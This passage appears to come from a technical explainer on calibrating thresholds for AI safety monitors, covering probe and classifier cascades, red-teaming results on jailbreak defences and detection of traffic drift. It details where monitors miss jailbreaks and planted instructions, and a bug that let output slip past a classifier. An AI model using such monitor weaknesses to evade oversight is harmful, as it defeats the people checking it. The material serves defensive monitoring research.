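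Recall varied far more than the false-alarm rate. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the work, reports recall at a false-alarm limit of 20%. The monitor caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs on a dataset called FineHarm but 32% on Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, where e-valuator caught 54%.

Schirmer and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets mainly to the scores. For FineHarm they used a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier trained on that dataset to detect harm token by token. For the red-teaming conversations they used Llama Guard, which was not trained for the task. The same threshold rule and limit thus gave excellent recall on one dataset and poor recall on the other. A limit of 20% is also 2,000 times looser than the one in the example, so even the 99.5% recall is weak evidence about recall when harm is rare.

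### What the guarantees leave open

These methods all assume that the harmless calibration cases resemble the harmless cases the monitor will process in use. More calibration data of the same kind can't fix a mismatch. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies flagged 7.8% and 35.9% of new harmless replies from two models. Karne's thresholds, set to flag 1% of one collection of chatbot messages, flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another.

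The confidence level also applies only to a single threshold on a fixed student. If engineers retrain the student, they need to set the threshold again. If they try 20 versions on the same sample, each with a 5% chance of breaking the limit, they should expect about one to break it. Picking the version with the highest recall may favour one that does.

Even when every assumption holds, a limit on false alarms does not guarantee any level of recall. A monitor with random scores can meet a 0.01% limit, but it will catch only 0.01% of the harmful messages. In Karne's tests, Qwen3Guard missed all 344 requests at a limit of 0.1%.

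Schirmer and colleagues show that the method can limit misses instead. The tester calibrates on harmful cases and picks the highest threshold that keeps the share of misses within a limit. However, harmful cases are scarce, and this version doesn't limit false alarms. In the paper's mathematics tests, the false-alarm rate was high whenever the permitted share of misses was low.

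## Thresholds when a larger model checks the flagged cases

A cascade has at least two thresholds. The student passes any message that scores below an escalation threshold and sends the rest to a larger model, which flags those that score above its own flagging threshold. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two text guards that can work this way. The smaller one, with 0.8 billion parameters, checks every request, and the larger one, with 4 billion, can recheck uncertain cases.

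### Recall through two stages

The system catches a harmful message only if the student escalates it and the larger model then flags it. System recall is therefore

$$R=R_1\times R_2,$$

where *R*₁ is the share of harmful messages that the student escalates and *R*₂ is the share of those escalated messages that the larger model flags. If the student escalates 95 of the day's 100 harmful messages and the larger model flags 90% of those, system recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. The larger model never sees the other five, so replacing it with a perfect one would raise recall only to 95%. Those five will not turn up in a review of escalated cases either, which is the same bias that comes from checking only flagged messages.

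*R*₂ can differ from the larger model's recall on all harmful messages. Suppose the larger model would catch 90 of the 100 if it checked everything. If the five that the student passes are among the ten that the larger model would miss, the cascade still catches 90. If all five are among the 90, the cascade catches 85. When either monitor can flag a message, a second monitor is nearly useless if it misses the same messages as the first. Shared misses matter less in a cascade, because passing a message that the larger model would have missed anyway doesn't reduce the number caught.

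The simplest way to measure system recall is to send the same gold-labelled harmful cases through both stages. OpenAI did not do this for its ChatGPT Agent monitor.

### Two budgets

False-positive rates multiply in the same way. Suppose the student on the example service escalates 1% of traffic, or 100,000 messages a day, and reviewers can handle 1,000 false alarms a day. The larger model can then wrongly flag up to 1% of the harmless messages it receives. Without the larger model, the student would need a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a hundred times lower.

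The escalation threshold depends on how many messages the operator can send to the larger model. The operator can set it without labels, because every escalated message counts equally toward that limit, whether or not it is harmful. In a sample of a million recent messages, the threshold for escalating 1% of them is roughly the 10,000th-highest score, and the true escalation rate will typically be within about 0.01 percentage points of the target.

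The flagging threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept. To set it, the operator needs harmless messages that the student has escalated. These look more dangerous than ordinary messages, so the larger model will probably flag more of them by mistake. Showing with 95% confidence that its FPR on them is below 1% takes at least 299 such messages. At an escalation rate of 1%, the operator would have to run the student on about 30,000 messages to collect that many, but would run the larger model only on the 299 escalated ones.

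An operator can also choose the recall first, as OpenAI did for its biology classifier. For an earlier cascade of two text classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold to escalate the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. The traffic then determines how many messages the larger model has to check, so for a given student the operator can choose the recall or the escalation rate, but not both.

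A stricter escalation threshold saves a larger share of the total compute when the first stage is small. In that earlier cascade, the first classifier was about a third of the size of the second, used about a third of the compute per input, and escalated around 10% of traffic. It accounted for about 77% of the total compute, so halving escalations would have saved only about 12%. When the first stage is an activation probe, almost all of the compute goes to escalations. A very small distilled text classifier would be closer to the probe.

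Some cascades add an upper threshold, above which the first stage flags a message without running the larger model. For rare harms this saves few calls to the larger model, because few messages score that high. It also removes the larger model's check on those messages, many of which can be false alarms. In the calibration example, only 37.5% of the messages that scored above 0.999 were harmful.

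Other cascades escalate the scores within a distance δ of some central value *c*. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the share escalated as the area under the distribution of scores, *p*(*s*), across that band:

$$E(\delta)=\int_{c-\delta}^{c+\delta}p(s)\,ds.$$

With *c* = 0.15, a δ of 0.05 escalates messages that score from 0.10 to 0.20, but a δ of 0.15 escalates all those that score from 0 to 0.30. Nearly every message on the example service should score close to zero, so the wider band would send almost all the traffic to the larger model.

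### Weights instead of limits

The alternative to a fixed limit on false alarms is to give each kind of error a weight and pick the threshold with the lowest total:

$$\min_t\; w_F\,F(t)+w_M\,\big(1-R(t)\big).$$

Here *w_F* is the weight on the false-positive rate and *w_M* the weight on the miss rate. Suppose an operator is choosing between two thresholds:

| Threshold | Recall | FPR | Total with weights 10 and 1 | Total with weights 50 and 1 |
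|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90% | 0.5% | 15.0 | 35.0 |
| Higher | 80% | 0.01% | 20.1 | 20.5 |

Weights of 10 and 1 favour the lower threshold, although it raises 50,000 false alarms a day. The rule doesn't cap false alarms, so it suits an operator who can expand the review team or send false alarms to another model. An operator with a fixed number of reviewers needs a limit on how many false alarms the threshold can raise.

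Weights of 10 and 1 seem to treat false alarms as more serious than misses. But on the example service, one percentage point of FPR is 100,000 messages a day, while one percentage point of missed harm is a single message. If *C_M* is the cost of one miss and *C_F* the cost of one false alarm, the weights imply that

$$\frac{C_M}{C_F}=\frac{w_M}{w_F}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

At a base rate of 0.001%, weights of 10 and 1 make one miss as bad as about 10,000 false alarms, while weights of 50 and 1 make it as bad as about 2,000. The lower threshold catches ten more harmful messages but raises 49,000 more false alarms, or 4,900 for each extra catch, so the first set of weights favors the lower threshold and the second favors the higher one. If a tenth of all messages were harmful, weights of 10 and 1 would make a miss slightly less serious than a false alarm, so an operator needs an estimate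 of the base rate to judge whether a set of weights is sensible.

A fixed limit involves the same judgement implicitly. An operator who chooses the higher threshold to stay within a 0.01% limit has decided that catching one more harmful message is not worth 4,900 false alarms.

### The Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues weighted different types of error to set thresholds for activation probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Wrongly flagging a student's question about a famous data breach therefore counted much less than wrongly flagging a request for help with a spreadsheet.

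They chose each probe's threshold on validation data and then measured its errors on a different kind of test data. The ordinary short prompts were unrelated to coding in the validation set but all about coding in the test set. They did not use very long prompts, most containing hundreds of thousands of tokens, to train the main probes or set their thresholds. This is a harder and more realistic test than splitting one dataset in two.

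The table shows results for a linear probe, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the probe the team selected for further experiments. It also shows results for the selected design when missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5.

| Input | Linear probe | Selected probe | Selected probe, miss weight 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
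| Ordinary, very long | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Security questions, short | 11.4% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 14.1% |
| Security questions, several turns | 8.2% | 11.5% | 1.6% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 8.6% | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Very long | 99.1% | 3.0% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| Several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 39.4% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten by an LLM | 47.6% | 42.5% | 69.6% | 20.7% |

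The linear probe missed almost all the very long attacks because it averages its scores over the whole prompt. A short harmful passage has almost no effect on the average when thousands of harmless ones surround it. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Another probe that takes a maximum missed none of the very long attacks, but it also flagged 82% of harmless prompts of that length.

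The selected probe's FPR of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts would produce 70,000 false alarms a day on the example service. That is 70 times as many as the reviewers can handle, even though this kind of error had the highest weight.

Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. For the selected design, the higher weight roughly halved the share of short attacks missed and more than tripled the false positive rate on ordinary short prompts. The weights also influenced which of 100 training runs the team kept, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. The team also tried hard limits on false positives, but found the results confusing because small changes could shift them abruptly.

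The weights affected which monitor looked best. With a weight of 5 on misses, Flash had a weighted test error of 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe. With a weight of 1, the probe did better, at 0.88% compared with 1.32%, although Flash's verdicts had not changed. A standard attention probe came third under those weights while missing 92% of very long attacks. A single weighted figure can hide a failure like that, so error rates by type of input are still needed.

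The team then combined the selected probe with Flash. The probe let through prompts with very low scores, flagged those with very high scores and sent the rest to Flash. To find the best pair of thresholds, the method starts by sending every prompt to Flash. It then moves prompts to the probe from either end of the score range, each time choosing the end that adds less error per Flash call avoided. The two ends can be treated separately because letting through more low-scoring prompts doesn't change what happens to high-scoring ones.

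The resulting cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Escalating more prompts beyond the best point made the results worse, because Flash is wrong about some prompts that the probe gets right. Kramár and colleagues give two different figures for the share of prompts escalated at the best point, 8% and about 3%. If all prompts were equally long, escalating even 3% would cost about a thirty-third as much as using Flash for everything, so the one-fiftieth figure may describe a different pair of thresholds.

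The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weak, though its large saving in cost is much better supported. The 95% intervals of most settings overlap, and the team warns against reading much into their order. Its intervals for probes cover variation between training runs but not chance variation in the test set. The team also identified the best thresholds by plotting errors on the test data, which favours the cascade. Some groups in the test were also small. The error rates on harmless multi-turn security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests there were only 61 of them. If so, the selected probe's rate of 11.5% would have an interval from 6% to 22%.

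A distilled text classifier might make quite different mistakes from these probes. The method for choosing thresholds needs only scores and labelled examples, so it would work for either.

### What production traffic can show

For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic used limits instead of weights. It tried many pairs of thresholds for its input and output classifiers and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) within three limits:

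- an increase of 0.5 percentage points in the FPR on WildChat conversations with several turns (WildChat is a public collection of chatbot conversations)
- an FPR of 5% on single-turn WildChat prompts
- an increase of 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse

On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. But the red-teamers had spent their estimated 3,000 or more hours attacking an earlier prototype, which refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. None found a method that drew detailed answers to all ten test questions. An improved version for the same harms had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic and blocked more of a sample of the same attacks, but the red-teamers had no chance to adapt to it. The low refusal rates and the red-teaming results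 therefore come from different systems with different thresholds.

Cunningham and colleagues measured both on the same system. In the month-long test on live Claude traffic, the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated, which would have kept the refusal rate to 0.05%. Some of the refusals may have been correct, so the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. On the example service, that rate would mean up to 5,000 false alarms a day.

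Live traffic gave no estimate of recall because nobody knew which exchanges were harmful, either among the 94.5% that the probe passed or among the rest. A system that never escalated or refused anything would have scored even better on cost and refusals.

Red-teamers provided the missing evidence by spending about 1,736 hours trying to defeat the system. The team recorded a high-risk vulnerability if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table compares four systems. An "exchange classifier" reads the model's reply together with the user's prompt.

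| System | Relative cost | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.2) |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1 to 3.2) |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.1) |
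| Final cascade, with a probe as first stage | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 (0.01 to 2.8) |

The final cascade used by far the least compute, though two of the others refused slightly less traffic. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust, but a single vulnerability is too little evidence to establish that. The interval around its vulnerability rate includes the rates of all the other systems, and the true uncertainty is greater because attempts by the same person are not independent.

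The vulnerability rate isn't a miss rate either, because red-teamers learn from their failures and keep trying, and their attempts are not a random sample of what real attackers would send. The closest thing to a recall test used about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming. With each system set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a cascade that began with a probe stopped more of the successful attacks than the small text classifier did alone, and used about a hundredth of the computation.

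A cascade can outperform its second stage if it combines the two stages' scores. The final system gives the probe's logit a weight of 0.55 and the text classifier's 0.45. Combining them helps because the probe and the text classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than two text classifiers did. A distilled text classifier as the first stage would probably add less, especially if the second stage is its teacher.

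Red-teaming can also expose faults outside the classifiers. One report on the 2025 prototype seemed to describe a completely successful attack, but the cause was a software error that no test of the thresholds would have found. The error let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged its reply.

### Which cases gain from escalation

Many cascades escalate the cases the first monitor is least certain about. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* that this wastes calls to the larger model, because the first monitor's uncertainty doesn't show whether the larger model will do better. In one of their examples, an activation probe correctly gave a medical note a low score for high stakes. The note was still among the most uncertain fifth of its batch, so the uncertainty rule escalated it, and the larger model got it wrong. In another,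 the probe was confidently wrong about a conversation on damaging a car, so the rule did not escalate it, though the larger model would have corrected the mistake.

Pona and colleagues instead estimate how much escalation would help. For a message *x* with correct label *y*, they define the delegation value as

$$v(x,y)=P_{\text{larger}}(y\mid x)-P_{\text{probe}}(y\mid x),$$

the extra probability that the larger model gives to the correct label. A positive value means that escalation would improve the score. Nobody knows the correct label when a new message arrives, so they train a second probe to predict *v*, using labelled examples that both monitors have already scored. The cascade escalates a message when the predicted value is above a threshold.

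The tests used four datasets in which half the cases were high-stakes. With a 27-billion-parameter model as the second stage and escalations capped at 35% of cases, the new method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the uncertainty rule. The advantage grew to 6.6 points when the second stage was a 1-billion-parameter model that did worse than the probe on average. When the cap was 80%, the new method escalated only about 35% of cases to this weaker model, while the uncertainty rule escalated the full 80%.

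The uncertainty rule in this comparison escalates the cases whose scores are closest to the median, which is reasonable when half the cases are positive. On the example service, the median message is ordinary chat, so escalating the 1% of messages closest to the median would send the larger model messages that don't need checking.

Delegation value counts correcting a false alarm as much as correcting a miss, which is a different weakness when harm is rare, because false alarms are then far more common. An operator worried about a few severe harms would have to give misses more weight, which requires the same judgement as choosing weights for a threshold.

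The method can guarantee, at a chosen confidence level, either that the escalation rate stays below a limit or that overall accuracy stays above a minimum. The guarantee depends on the calibration cases and the new cases being independent draws from the same distribution. Pona and colleagues tested the accuracy guarantee on 500 random splits of their data, with a minimum of 80% and a permitted failure rate of 10%. Accuracy fell below the minimum in 5.6% of the splits with their method, compared with 43.6% with a simpler rule that accepted any threshold with an observed accuracy of at least 80%. However, their method found no acceptable threshold in 34% of the splits. In the rest, it escalated 45% of cases on average, compared with 21% for the simpler rule.

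Neither guarantee covers recall. On the example service, a cascade that flags nothing is 99.999% accurate and would satisfy almost any minimum.

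## What happens to thresholds when traffic changes

A threshold keeps its false-positive rate only while traffic resembles the sample used to set it. Traffic keeps changing as new users arrive and attackers find new wording. Some changes show up in the number of false alarms within hours, but others can halve recall without any visible sign.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose the monitor on the example service has an FPR of 0.01% and a recall of 80%. On 10 million messages a day, it raises 1,000 false alarms and catches 80 of the 100 harmful messages, so its precision is 7.4%. The table shows four changes that could happen while the monitor and its threshold stay the same.

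| What changes | Example | FPR | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.01% | 80% | 7.4% |
| Harmless traffic | Security students now send 1% of messages, and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of theirs | 0.03% | 80% | 2.6% |
| Base rate | Harmful messages rise from 100 to 300 a day | 0.01% | 80% | 19.4% |
| Kinds of harm | Half of the harmful messages use new wording, and the monitor catches 20% of those | 0.01% | 50% | 4.8% |
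| Policy | A new rule bans 1,000 messages a day that were allowed before, and the monitor already flagged 50 of them | 0.0095% | 11.8% | 12.0% |

A change in the base rate doesn't affect a threshold set for a chosen FPR, but scores interpreted as probabilities need a new base-rate correction. A change in policy can move all three rates even though the monitor flags the same 1,080 messages. In the example, precision rises because 50 former false alarms now count as correct, while recall falls sharply. A distilled classifier doesn't take the written policy as input, so its recall stays low until someone relabels the training data and retrains the classifier.

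Several of these changes can happen at once. The very long prompts in the Gemini study changed both the false-positive rate and the miss rate. In Gao's test of planted instructions, two monitors had twice the permitted false-positive rate on new tasks.

### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied threshold transfer, which means whether a threshold set on one body of traffic keeps its FPR on another. They tested four detectors that use a model's internals:

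- MTK, which compares a prompt's internal states with those of stored harmless and malicious examples
- GradSafe, which does a similar comparison with gradients
- HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal in the internal states
- a linear probe

A fifth detector, windowed perplexity, uses only the text and flags passages to which a language model assigns low probability. The team ran all five detectors on four older open chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each) against twelve families of jailbreaks.

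Each threshold was first set to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of real-user prompts, the MTK detector's false positive rate was 11.6% with Llama-3, 23.6% with Llama-2, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral. On WildChat, which also contains real-user prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had false positive rates above 5%.

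Chance explains little of this overshoot. With only 200 calibration prompts, an unlucky sample could give an FPR of up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates on ToxicChat were higher. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat also overshot less, so the main problem was the kind of prompt in the sample. Removing WildChat prompts that contained obvious jailbreak phrases made little difference.

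For MTK and the linear probe, part of the cause was that some of their harmless reference examples also came from Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues excluded those exact prompts from the calibration sample, but other Dolly prompts still scored lower than real users' prompts, which made the threshold too low. A distilled student could easily have the same problem if the operator sets its threshold on unused prompts from the student's training datasets, because those prompts may resemble the training data more closely than live traffic does.

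Thresholds set on one of the real-user collections transferred better to the other, but still imperfectly. Even real-user prompts don't guarantee a good match, since the overshoot in Karne's tests occurred between two collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

### Recall after recalibration

When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, MTK's FPR on new ToxicChat prompts returned to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but most detectors then caught far fewer attacks. The table gives some of the results, with recall averaged over the twelve families.

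| Detector and model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama-2 | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| MTK, Llama-3 | 11.6% | 93.3% | 74.2% |
| Linear probe, Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |
| GradSafe, Mistral | 30.4% | 75.4% | 35.0% |
| HiddenDetect, Mistral | 2.6% | 3.7% | 9.4% |

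Much of the recall in the third column came from thresholds that also flagged up to 30% of harmless prompts. HiddenDetect on Mistral was the exception, because its Dolly threshold had been too strict. Recalibration raised its recall, but only to 9.4%.

Recall on a single attack family can change even more than average recall. With Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of one family at an FPR of 5.4% and 100% of it at 7.6%. Those rates correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms on 500 harmless test prompts. MTK's AUROC for this family was 0.942, but most of the attacks scored just below the highest-scoring harmless prompts, so a tiny change in the threshold could determine whether MTK caught them. All the attacks in the published data for this family made the same underlying request, so the team built a version with 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 11% of those at the recalibrated threshold.

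At a limit of 1%, the linear probe on Llama-3 had the highest mean recall of any detector that used model internals, 41.6%. MTK had the highest mean AUROC on the same model, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks.

These figures can't be used to predict a distilled text classifier's recall, because most of the detectors work quite differently. Several features of the study may also make the detectors look better than they would in use. The attackers did not adapt to them, and even the 1% limit is 100 times looser than the example service's. MTK's results also depend on the random seed, and the published seeds ranked first or second by mean AUROC out of about 50 the team tried. But the study also counts every attack prompt, including those that wouldn't have produced anything dangerous. In a manual check of 40 replies that an automated grader had classed as harmful, only three contained harm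 that someone could act on.

Karne's text guards, which are closer to distilled students, also lost recall. Keeping the FPR at 1% on LMSYS required thresholds that flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. At those thresholds, WildGuard let through 258 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording, up from 177, and Qwen3Guard let through 330, up from 245.

Recalibrating on the wrong harmless data can reduce recall and still leave false alarms above the limit. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* tested a guardrail that flags an AI agent's replies when they resemble the text the agent retrieved. The recalibrated threshold exceeded the false-alarm limit on new harmless replies. It also caught only one of 19 replies that passed an attacker's instructions on to other agents, down from 11 at the default threshold.

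### Why a loss of recall is hard to see

An operator can recheck the FPR on fresh traffic without any labels, because nearly all of it is harmless. On the example service, the monitor normally flags about 1,080 messages a day, with random variation of about 33. If the FPR doubled, the monitor would flag about 2,080, far more than chance could explain.

Rechecking recall requires new harmful cases, and the flagged messages can't supply a fair sample of them. Suppose the operator responds to the security students by raising the threshold until false alarms return to 1,000 a day, and recall falls from 80% to 55%. Reviewers now confirm 55 harmful messages a day instead of 80, but they would also confirm about 55 if recall had stayed at 80% and the number of harmful messages had dropped from 100 to 69. The number of confirmed cases depends on both recall and the number of harmful messages, so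 reviewers can't tell from it which one changed.

Running a stored set of gold-labelled harmful cases at the new threshold would reveal this loss of recall with almost no effort. It would miss any loss caused by new kinds of harm, which the stored set doesn't contain.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly such a set can go out of date. They trained a detector on the first month of a dataset containing 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. Over the next nine months, the detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A test set collected in the first month would still have shown a miss rate near 0.2%.

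A small number of new cases can reveal a large fall in recall. If the monitor catches only 10 of 20 recent harmful cases, the 95% interval for recall runs from 30% to 70%, which excludes the original 80%. But those cases must come from a source that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as user reports, investigations or new red-teaming.

### Tests for drift

An operator who tests for a change every day at the usual 5% significance level has about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks, even if nothing changes. Sequential tests limit the chance of any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

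*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction-powered inference to detect when a deployed model's error rate has risen. In each round, the operator collects a few gold labels and has a second model label a larger batch. The method uses the gold labels to correct the second model's labels, then averages the deployed model's error rate over all rounds so far. It raises an alarm when the lower confidence bound on that average exceeds the upper bound on the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

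The limit on false alarms holds no matter how inaccurate the labelling model is. But every round needs at least one gold label, and the gold-labelled cases must be a random sample of that round's traffic.

The tests used one gold label and 15 model labels per round. On images that became steadily noisier, the true average error crossed the limit at round 600. The method raised the alarm around round 760, and a version that used only the gold labels raised it around round 800. A method with no gold labels never raised it. On a question-answering task, the error crossed the limit at round 280, and the alarms came at about round 500 with the model labels and 530 without them. The model labels therefore saved 30 to 40 rounds, but the alarms still came 160 to 220 rounds late. The tests allowed a false alarm probability as high as 25%, and a stricter setting would take longer to detect the change.

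Zhang and colleagues also derive an approximate delay for the version that uses only gold labels. With one label per round and a change that is present from the start,

$$\tau\approx\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda\Delta-\psi(\lambda)\,p(1-p)},\qquad \psi(\lambda)=-\log(1-\lambda)-\lambda.$$

Here *p* is the error rate after the change, Δ is how far it exceeds the alarm limit, δ is the permitted chance of a false alarm, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The table applies the formula to the example service, with δ at 5% and the best λ for each row.

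| What the operator tracks | Change | Alarm limit | Cases needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all messages flagged, as a stand-in for FPR | 0.01% to 0.02% | 0.015% | 560,000 messages, no labels | 80 minutes |
| Missed harms in a random sample | 20 to 50 a day (recall falls from 80% to 50%) | 35 a day | 16 million gold labels | 44 years at 1,000 labels a day |
| Misses among independently found harmful cases | 20% to 50% | 25% | 39 cases | 20 weeks at two cases a week |

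Labels from a teacher model would hardly shorten the 44 years, because the teacher's false alarms far outnumber the real harms. The only practical way to track recall is the method in the last row, and its delay depends on how quickly the operator finds new harmful cases.

The delay is longer when the change comes after a stable period, because the method averages over all past rounds. If the operator has recorded 100 cases with a 20% miss rate and the rate then jumps to 50%, the average takes another 20 cases to reach 25%. Restarting the average regularly would shorten the delay, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

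*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) tests for changes in calibration instead. For each case, the test computes where the true outcome fell within the model's predicted distribution, as a number between 0 and 1. If calibration is stable, the latest number is equally likely to have any rank among all the numbers so far. The test simulates bets on the ranks that have come up most often, and raises an alarm if the winnings reach 20 times the original stake. If calibration is stable, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%.

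Farran ran the test on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 cases for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the data and spread. ADWIN, an older detector that has no guarantee over unlimited monitoring, was faster in all three settings, with delays of 27, 27 and 115 cases. It raised false alarms in 0.9% of the streams.

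The test assumes that cases are independent and come from a single distribution until the change. Chat traffic varies by hour and by day of the week, so it could break this assumption. The test also becomes less sensitive after a long stable period, and it raises an alarm when calibration improves as well as when it gets worse.

The test also needs the true outcome of every case, which is the main obstacle for rare harms. A random sample of 1,919 messages from the example service would contain 0.02 harmful messages on average. It would be more practical to run the test on the 1,080 flagged messages that reviewers label each day. This could detect a change in how often messages with a given score are harmful, but it would not measure the harms that the monitor misses.

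### Fresh labels when the teacher is also out of date

An operator who detects a change can label recent traffic with the teacher and retrain the student. This can work well if the teacher still judges the new traffic correctly. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own labels rather than a separate teacher's. At an FPR of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the detector trained only once. Retraining on human labels for every prompt did no better.

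The paper attributes this success to how slowly jailbreaks changed. It also depended on having enough human labels at the start. When the detector began with one week of human labels instead of a month, retraining on its own labels gave a recall of 97.5% at a 1% FPR, slightly worse than the 98.0% it had without retraining.

Rare harms are a much harder case. About one prompt in six in this dataset was a jailbreak, so at an FPR of 0.1%, more than 99% of the prompts the detector flagged were jailbreaks. On the example service, only 7.4% of flagged messages are harmful, so a student retrained on its own flags would mostly learn to repeat its false alarms.

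A larger teacher may recognise some new harms that the student misses, and it can use information that the student never sees. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 LLM judges on prompts with slang and events from after July 2024. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 by 0.06 on average. The explanations made no consistent difference on prompts in four other languages, probably because the judges already knew most of the regional terms.

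The judges were much worse at following a changed policy. Alloula and colleagues gave them two altered definitions of harm, one of which allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any mention of sexual content. On the multilingual prompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. They also performed about as well with no policy as with the standard one, which suggests they relied mostly on what they had learned in training. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar problem with image guardrails, which often recognised risky content but did not reliably follow a new policy.

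If a teacher misses two-thirds of the changes that a new policy requires, a student trained on its labels will probably miss most of them too, and its agreement with the teacher won't drop. One simple remedy is to avoid the word "safe". When Alloula and colleagues had the judges sort prompts into class 1 and class 2, with the same definitions but no mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts when the policies changed.

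New attacks can also defeat several possible teachers at once. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, with human labels on replies that attacks had drawn from four models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. For some types of request, they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so adding more teachers would not have helped. However, people labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged. This left out the many clear refusals that are easy to classify, so the judges' accuracy on ordinary traffic should be much higher.

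An operator should therefore test the teacher on a few dozen gold-labelled cases of the new kind before using it to relabel everything. Even correct new examples can lower recall. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference examples with ones that resembled an attack it often missed, then reset the threshold. With Llama-3, recall on that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while mean recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, recall on the targeted attack fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and mean recall on the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A retrained student may behave differently, because MTK compares prompts with stored examples, but the operator should still retest the older harms at the new threshold.
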